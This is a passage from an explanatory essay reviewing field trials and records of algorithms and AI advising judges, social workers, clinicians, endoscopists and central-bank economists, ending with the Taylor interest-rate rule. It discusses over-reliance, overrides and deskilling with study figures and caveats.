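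- Without the assessment: (*N* − 600) people who had to post cash needlessly + 150 who missed court = *N* − 450
- With the assessment: (*N* − 610) + 140 = *N* − 470

The assessment prevented 20 mistakes, whatever *N* is. The method can measure only the difference between the two totals, not how many mistakes the judge made in total.

Evaluating the formula by itself is harder because the judge decided every case. The formula and the judge can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. At hearings where the judge did not see the assessment, the judge released 195 people on a signature bond against the recommendation, and the records show whether they missed court. If, say, 40 of them did, the judge was right about 155 and the formula about 40. Nobody knows how the 89 people who were denied a signature bond against the recommendation would have behaved if they had been given one. But even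 if the formula was right about all 89, its total would be only 129, so the judge would still be more accurate. When the known cases are more evenly split, the unknown ones could make either the judge or the formula more accurate, and the method gives only a range of possible results.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real outcomes and found that showing the judge the assessment did not change the judge's error rate. The formula alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have done so. A large language model they tested in the same way also did worse than the judge.

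The calculation assumes that the assessment affects an arrestee only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told people their scores and frightened them into coming back. The calculation also counts a decision as correct only if it matches what the person would have done, although a judge may reasonably worry more about one kind of mistake than the other. The larger limitation is that the trial evaluated only one judge. Still, the result is consistent with the research on AI in criminal courts reviewed in *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), which concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

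### Child protection in Colorado

Child protection agencies have to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss each new report and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

The trial added an algorithm's score to some of these teams' discussions. The score rated each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The social workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, and they also had the caller's account. They didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases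 where it was available.

Households were randomly assigned to have their score shown to the team or withheld, and they kept that assignment if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the research. The Centre for Social Data Analytics had developed the algorithm and also supplied the random assignments. Because of a coding error, a few households' chances of assignment depended on the number of siblings, and Grimon and Mills corrected for this in their analysis.

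In the child protection trial, researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, because the agency's own records reflect the decisions being tested. Children whose teams could see a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. Harm was also 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment.

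These are the most encouraging results for AI advice in this group of trials, but they are fragile. The fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the fall in the index narrowly meets it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills specified the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. All six moved in the right direction, which is reassuring, but the estimate for doctor-confirmed maltreatment could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often the agency removed them.

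The teams investigated children at almost the same rate at every level of the score, and seeing the score barely changed this. Teams that saw scores did not investigate more families overall, but they chose different ones. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower than in the group without scores. Among those they did investigate, the share found with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

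An algorithm can improve decisions without anyone following it, and there are good reasons to depart from this score. A child with no history who makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, but the law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history gets a high score, but another visit might achieve little if the agency visited last month. The team needs to know how much an investigation would help, and the score only predicts how bad things are likely to get.

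Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support, as they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior", when a score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This evidence is indirect, and the score may have worked partly by reminding teams to consider the family's past.

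Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be complementarity. This evidence is weaker than their comparison with unaided teams, because they had no group in which the algorithm decided and had to estimate how it would have done.

Critics fear that an algorithm trained on past decisions will reproduce past discrimination. In this trial, teams without a score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and the gap nearly disappeared when teams could see a score. But only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to narrow, but this could be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these differences, which Grimon and Mills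 traced to an error in how the statistical software combined the estimates.

### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see patients on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the consultation and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer makes the final decision and can ignore a yellow warning, but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

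Michigan Public (2026) describes how an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest during a visit. The infant was referred to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool with the referral and says she would otherwise have missed the defect. Two large studies tested whether the tool helps patients in general.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to 57 officers who had the tool with visits to 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one avoided for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes from officers with the tool.

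The assignment was close to random, but Korom and colleagues do not fully document it. They write in the main text that Penda randomly assigned half the officers in each clinic, but in a footnote they write that its procedure was "equivalent to" doing so. The analysis does not include officers who left before the rollout began. One group of clinics accounted for 43% of visits with the tool and 34% of those without it.

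OpenAI's involvement is a bigger reason for caution. It made the underlying model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The raters weren't told which group each note came from, which limits any bias in their judgements. But the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so a doctor who reads only the notes may still mistake better writing for better care. When Penda phoned patients, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

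The second study was a proper randomised trial. The global health organisation PATH (2025) announced it four months before the first study's results came out. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that a statistician randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool. The paper's authors include staff of Penda and PATH, but nobody from OpenAI. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported the Birmingham researchers.

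The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction partly because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

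The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run, but officers were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's response was not justified. Officers seem mostly to have relied on the advice too little, which may be one reason the tool did not clearly help patients even though its advice was good.

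Over-reliance was a problem with an earlier version of the tool, which officers had to open by clicking a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 consultations from 2024. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and in 67 of those the officer's final notes included some or all of that advice. When the officer's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the tool's advice led to a full correction in only about a fifth of cases. The follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

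Officers in the trial's control group had probably learned something from AI already. All the clinics had the earlier version of the tool in 2024, and the trial began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended. In that study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If some of them later worked in the control group, the trial would understate the difference between having AI and never having had it.

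### What changes outside the laboratory

The Swedish and Kenyan trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so their good results do not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In Wisconsin, where the judge could be compared with the algorithm alone, the judge did better. That result is no reason to expect people to beat AI elsewhere, because a language model that outscores physicians on written cases is a much stronger adviser than a formula based on nine facts about an arrestee.

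How people and AI share the work explains part of the difference. In Colorado, the algorithm summarised past events while the social workers considered the current situation. In most laboratory experiments, people and AI answered the same question. In MASAI, the software's score was used to choose which cases a second radiologist would read, much as Agarwal and colleagues recommended.

MASAI does not show that Swedish radiologists were immune to over-reliance. Software errors are much rarer in a screening programme than in Yan Chen's pilot study, so the overall results could look good even if each error misled radiologists just as easily, provided the software helped them with enough of the other images.

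Management also affects whether people act on a tool's alerts. In the first month of Penda's rollout, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers who never saw the alerts. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told officers how they ranked against their peers, and the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Korom and colleagues' results therefore reflect both the tool and a campaign to get people to use it, while Agweyu and colleagues' trial added no such incentives. Ranking people by how often they resolve an AI's alerts is a risky way to reduce under-reliance, because it also rewards them for following bad advice.

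The choice of outcome can decide whether a trial looks like a success. Goh and colleagues graded physicians' written reasoning. The nearest equivalent in the Kenyan trial was the rating of officers' notes, which improved, and the trial would have looked like a clear success if it had measured nothing else. But about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure within 14 days with or without AI, so even a real improvement in care could have raised that figure only slightly. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more, but they were so rare that detecting a modest effect on them would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

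A central bank could not run such a trial on its main decision. The Wisconsin researchers needed 1,891 hearings, and at eight meetings a year the FOMC would take more than two centuries to make as many decisions. A central bank could randomise something smaller, such as which of its economists see a model's inflation forecast before making their own.

Screening has advantages that few other expert tasks share. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes perceptual tasks, such as spotting a lesion, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns scattered facts into a diagnosis and a plan. A radiologist in a screening programme answers the same question about thousands of similar images, the software can free a second reader's time, and many misses come to light within two years. An officer in Nairobi may face any of hundreds of conditions and has no second reader. The software there works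 only from what the officer types, so it could not have taken the whoosh into account if Njeri had not written it down.

Even another screening programme can't assume that it will get the Swedish results. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara program, and images given the top score went to a second radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with an older one. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half of those women would still have had only one radiologist look at their images.

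## What records of deployed systems show about overrides and lost skill

The Wisconsin bail trial evaluated a single judge, but courts and clinics that have used an algorithm for years have records on everyone who worked with it. Researchers can use these records to see whether some people override the algorithm better than others and whether habits change over time. These people also had ordinary reasons to be careful or to protect themselves. In Kentucky, bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear from a mistake.

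These systems weren't set up as experiments, so researchers can't use random assignment to get around the selective labels problem (nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released).

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution using bail records from New York City. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court if released. They then made use of the differences between judges, some of whom release many more people than others even though defendants are assigned to them largely at random.

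Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. Suppose the algorithm then jails the 100 people it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. Because all 900 were actually released, the records show which of them missed court. If 45 of those 100 did, the algorithm would have released 800 people, of whom 90 missed court, 22 fewer than under the strict judge.

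This comparison can show only the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate what the algorithm could do for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm could have cut crime (in this study, mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are too high if judges jailed some people for good reasons that aren't in the records.

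A judge may also have aims that the model leaves out. For example, a judge may release a risky defendant because they worry more about violence than missed court dates, or because they don't want to jail a child's only parent. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime, and could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. They could not check for concern about a defendant's children. The judges had never seen this algorithm's predictions, so the study compares judges alone with the algorithm alone and doesn't test overrides.

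### Judges who override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had algorithmic risk scores. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. For each defendant, the judge received a report with one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation based on both. The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial services officer.

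A judge might override a recommendation simply because she is more lenient than the people who chose the cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

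Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the jailed defendants would have offended. To narrow this range, the researchers again relied on the roughly random assignment of cases to judges. They looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended the trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every low-scoring defendant had been released.

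Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than a coin toss would have. The 90% figure also appears in the version of the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They resembled the weaker judges in background, politics and years of experience, released similar shares of defendants, and overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar-looking cases. The one notable career difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

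The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions outperformed the model's predictions of them, so whatever else they considered helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model predicted, which suggests that their extra information mostly added noise.

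The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors listed in the report. After police arrested a released defendant in another case for a serious violent crime, these judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. When surveyed, they gave race and other demographic factors far more importance than the better judges did, who cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

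Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning "suggestive", and it is weaker than the evidence that most overrides did harm. But it adds to Grove and Meehl's count, which could not show whether a minority of experts use private information well. A court would struggle to identify these judges from their CVs and would have to compare the results of their past overrides with the algorithm's.

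These results seem to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge made fewer mistakes than the formula. The Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good. Or the formula may have lost accuracy because it was stricter than the judge, a disadvantage that Angelova and colleagues removed by comparing judges and formula at the same release rate. A formula can therefore rank defendants well and still make bad recommendations if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

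Overrides have also done badly outside the courts. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees, and another study in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But in *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found that reoffending fell when parole officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. This doesn't by itself show that the officers chose the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among parolees picked at random.

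None of these methods would work for interest rates, because a country has only one rate-setting committee, so months can't be randomly assigned to lenient or strict committees. A central bank could still check whether its economists' adjustments make a model's inflation forecasts more accurate.

### Sentencing in Virginia

The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent arrests, so different priorities probably do not explain the judges' poor performance. A sentencing judge has more to consider, including how much punishment the person deserves.

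*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia gave judges a score for the risk that a convicted person would reoffend. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no detectable improvement in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, a change that a short trial could have missed. In a 2021 lecture on the research, Stevenson added that the score had not reduced the number of people in prison either, although judges had been explicitly told that this was its purpose.

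Age is part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher scores, but judges were systematically lenient towards them. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. This leniency looks like a prediction error if reoffending is the only measure. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same objection in New York.

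A record of overrides can show that judges failed to minimise reoffending, but they were wrong only if minimising it was their job. Virginia could have made judges follow the score more strictly, but some young people would then have received longer sentences.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Even a doctor who overrides an AI well today may lose that skill. Bainbridge predicted this for people who supervise automated plants, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one medical study.

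*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using software in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. After that, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

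| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI.

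But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

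The last row of the table fits this explanation. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The three percentages are compatible with either explanation.

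The researchers also point out that the second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the second group was younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and age mattered more than sex in their analysis. They adjusted only for whether a patient was at least 60, which may not have fully accounted for the age difference.

The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's starting rate was unusually high, so some of the drop could be a return to normal after a lucky three months.

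It seems more plausible that the doctors paid less attention on days without AI than that they lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' abilities had not simply drifted over time, because such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that AI eroded their abilities so quickly. Reduced attention might also be easier to reverse than lost skill.

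In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors using AI may spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this safe only if clinics ensure doctors can still cope when the software fails, for example by scheduling practice without it. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

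### What later studies found

A Norwegian study published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory test.

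| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the 31% estimated in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one remains possible.

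The Norwegian study, which shares an author (Yuichi Mori) with the Polish one, does not directly refute it, partly because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may impair unaided performance only temporarily. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

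Evidence from Japan is also more reassuring about skill. According to a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates kept improving over three years while they also used AI. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors might have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

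In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in colonoscopies without AI as in those with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that software which highlights tiny growths may distract doctors from dangerous ones. If so, the detection rate could rise while care got worse, because finding a tiny adenoma counts as much as finding a large one. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer in the first place. The Polish study shows no such pattern, as its doctors found advanced adenomas at nearly the same rate in both periods without AI. These were rare enough, though, that a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

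The effect of AI on the skills of people who have never worked without it is still uncertain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study evaluated only six doctors, but its result suggests that learning with AI doesn't necessarily leave people less capable.

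### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some information about families' past contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

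*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, uses this accident to test whether people notice when a machine is wrong. The researchers could work out what each score should have been and compare it with the one the worker saw. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were still using the score, however. In a follow-up on the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that workers' decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessments overall after the tool arrived.

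The workers could spot a wrong score without knowing that the software had a fault. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that they had access to the correct information in the county's data systems. A worker who had just read about a family's three earlier investigations could see that a low score made little sense.

This differs from a broken-leg case, because the workers' advantage came from facts that the algorithm was supposed to have too. Someone who looks at the same data as the tool may add little to its accuracy when it works properly, but can notice when it breaks. A county that hid the family's history from workers, to save time or to stop them second-guessing the score, would remove this protection.

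The study compares workers' decisions with a corrected score, which could itself be a poor guide to what a child needed, so it does not show that those decisions made children safer. The workers also missed some errors.

Angelova and colleagues' results don't measure this benefit, because the score in their city worked well, predicting misconduct almost as accurately as far more sophisticated algorithms. They estimate that letting judges override this working tool led to 2.4 extra cases of misconduct per 100 released defendants. Suppose overrides have that effect whenever the tool works, and that a broken tool would cause 20 extra cases per 100, half of which judges would prevent. Letting judges override would then reduce misconduct overall only if the tool was broken more than about 19% of the time.

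The figure would be lower if the fault were more dangerous. An automatic check on the data would catch some faults without the harm from bad overrides, but only faults somebody had thought to check for. A court or agency could also limit routine overrides while letting staff see the underlying records and stop a case when the score contradicts them. That would still depend on staff knowing what a plausible score looks like. Allegheny's call workers may have known this because they were judging reports before the tool existed.

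## How central banks use AI and who sets the interest rate

Allegheny's call workers could spot a faulty score because they had the family's records in front of them. Members of a rate-setting committee are further from the raw data. Before they vote, their staff collect thousands of figures, turn them into forecasts and condense the forecasts into briefings. Some central banks now use AI in each of these tasks, though none of those described below reports giving it a vote.

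The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a survey by a training and research body for Asian central banks, drew replies from 19 of the 33 institutions it approached. Seventeen of them use AI, including 15 in their IT departments, 11 in macroeconomic research and 9 in monetary policy. Pilot projects counted as use, and banks with AI work to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey also reports that 18 institutions (95%) use AI for economic analysis and forecasting, which is one more than use AI at all, so that figure presumably includes planned uses. It does not show whether the nine banks using AI in monetary policy use it there to forecast inflation or to edit text.

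### Listening to companies

Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) regularly telephone large companies to ask about prices, wages and hiring. According to Philip Lane, a member of the bank's Executive Board, a language model now drafts a summary of each interview from the transcript and proposes numerical scores. A write-up that used to take about an hour now takes 20 to 30 minutes. Lane reports no loss of quality and says experts carefully review all AI output before anyone uses it, but he gives no figures on how often they correct it.

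Much depends on who reviews the draft. An economist who was on the call may notice that it left out an odd remark about suppliers, but a colleague who wasn't would have to read the whole transcript to find the omission, which would use up much of the time saved.

The ECB also wants to turn the interviews into numbers for its forecasting models. That would reduce the information that policymakers have and the models lack, since the models would include most of what employers said.

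Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* reported in August 2026 that the Federal Reserve chairman hopes real-time data from retailers, banks and other companies will become a better guide to inflation and growth than government surveys, which arrive late and are subject to revision. This is still an aspiration. Sales data can be collected quickly, but a retailer's customers are not a random sample of the country, which government surveys at least try to draw. Dozens of Fed employees were also trying out generative AI in a protected test environment at the time.

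### A forest of past months

The best-documented model is the one that the ECB uses to judge inflation risks. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, explain that it has been part of the bank's preparation for policy meetings since the end of 2022. It is a quantile regression forest, which works roughly as follows:

1. A decision tree sorts past months by yes-or-no questions, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%, until each group contains months that resemble one another.
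2. The computer builds many such trees, each from a different random selection of the data.
3. Economists run the latest figures through every tree to find the past months most like the present.
4. The inflation that followed those months gives a range of possible outcomes. If 84% of them, suitably weighted, were below 2.8%, then the model gives inflation an 84% chance of staying below 2.8%.

The ECB's version chooses among 60 variables covering expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions, whereas the standard models for this job use only a handful. The bank uses the middle of the range as a benchmark for its short-term projections, and the rest to judge which way a projection is more likely to be wrong. A projection near the bottom of the range carries "upside risk", meaning inflation will probably turn out higher than projected.

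Arce and colleagues compare the model with the official projections for 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the model's range for core inflation (which excludes energy and food) lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and actual core inflation was then 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the projection was near the middle of the range, it was closer to actual inflation. So the model was useful for spotting projections that were too low, at least that year. But the comparison covers only four quarters, and the team that made it includes two of the model's developers. The staff also updated the model several times a quarter and the projections only once, so the model's later forecasts used newer data.

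In its usual form, a forest of this kind can only reproduce or average outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict inflation higher than any in that data. An economist who knows that a war has just closed a shipping route would have a genuine broken-leg reason to depart from the forecast.

Lane says that AI at the ECB supports expert judgement and does not replace it. But Arce and colleagues write in a footnote that a more flexible model may reduce the need for judgement, especially where economists were using judgement to make up for the limits of older models.

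### Does judgement improve the forecast?

Central bank staff rarely publish a model's forecast unchanged. They adjust it for things the model can't account for, such as a tax change due in January, or because the number looks wrong. From Meehl's work, one would expect these adjustments to make the forecasts less accurate.

For inflation, older evidence favours human judgement. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a large set of methods in their 2013 survey, *Forecasting Inflation*, and found that forecasts made with judgement beat those from models, often by a wide margin. They also found that a very crude method was surprisingly competitive. It drew a smooth path from the experts' estimate of inflation in the current quarter to their long-run forecast. Much of the experts' advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing the current level of inflation and where it would probably settle,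 and less from predicting the path between them.

In its developers' tests, the ECB's forest, a machine-learning model that forecasts inflation, was about as accurate overall as the best conventional models, with each doing better in different periods. It also compared well with the judgement-based forecasts of institutions and professional forecasters, even though it couldn't use news about the future. Its forecasts moved closely with those of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks). The developers suggest that the economists' judgement may already have reflected some of what the forest captures about how inflation responds differently in unusual conditions.

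That reflects well on the economists, but it makes the two forecasts less useful together. Their agreement should make a policymaker only slightly more confident, as when a radiologist and software agree after reading the same X-ray.

None of this isolates the effect of the adjustments. To measure it, a bank would have to save both the model's forecast and the version its staff altered, then compare each with what happened. Even then, an answer would take a long time. If the staff's adjustments truly improve 60% of forecasts, the bank could expect 24 improvements out of 40 after ten years of quarterly forecasts. Adjustments that helped only half the time would do at least that well about 13% of the time. The real uncertainty would be greater, because forecasts for a year ahead overlap and one surprise, such as a jump in oil prices, can spoil four in a row.

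Language models have produced some striking results, but it is unclear what they show. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked Google's PaLM model to forecast American inflation as if it were making the forecasts at various dates between 2019 and 2023. In most years, its errors were smaller than those of a leading survey of professional forecasters. But Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici describe PaLM's forecasts as "in-sample", because the model may have seen the outcomes in training. A fair test needs forecasts of future inflation, and the model will be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

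### Setting the rate by formula

Suppose the forecast is settled. Someone still has to turn it into an interest rate, and economists were trying to do this by formula long before machine learning. In 1993 John Taylor of Stanford University proposed a rule that described the Fed's recent behaviour rather well:

*i* = *r*\* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the interest rate the central bank should set and π is inflation, with a target of 2%. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain, and it is negative when output falls short. The neutral rate, *r*\*, is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that would neither speed the economy up nor slow it down.

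Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the recommended rate by 1.5 points. This is deliberate, because if the bank raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just when the bank wanted to discourage it.

With inflation at 3%, an output gap of 1% and a neutral rate of 2%, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. If the neutral rate is 0.5% instead, the rule gives 4.5%. The table also includes the case where the economy is 1% below capacity.

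| Inflation | Output gap | Neutral rate | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 6.0% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 3% | −1% | 2% | 5.0% |
| 3% | −1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

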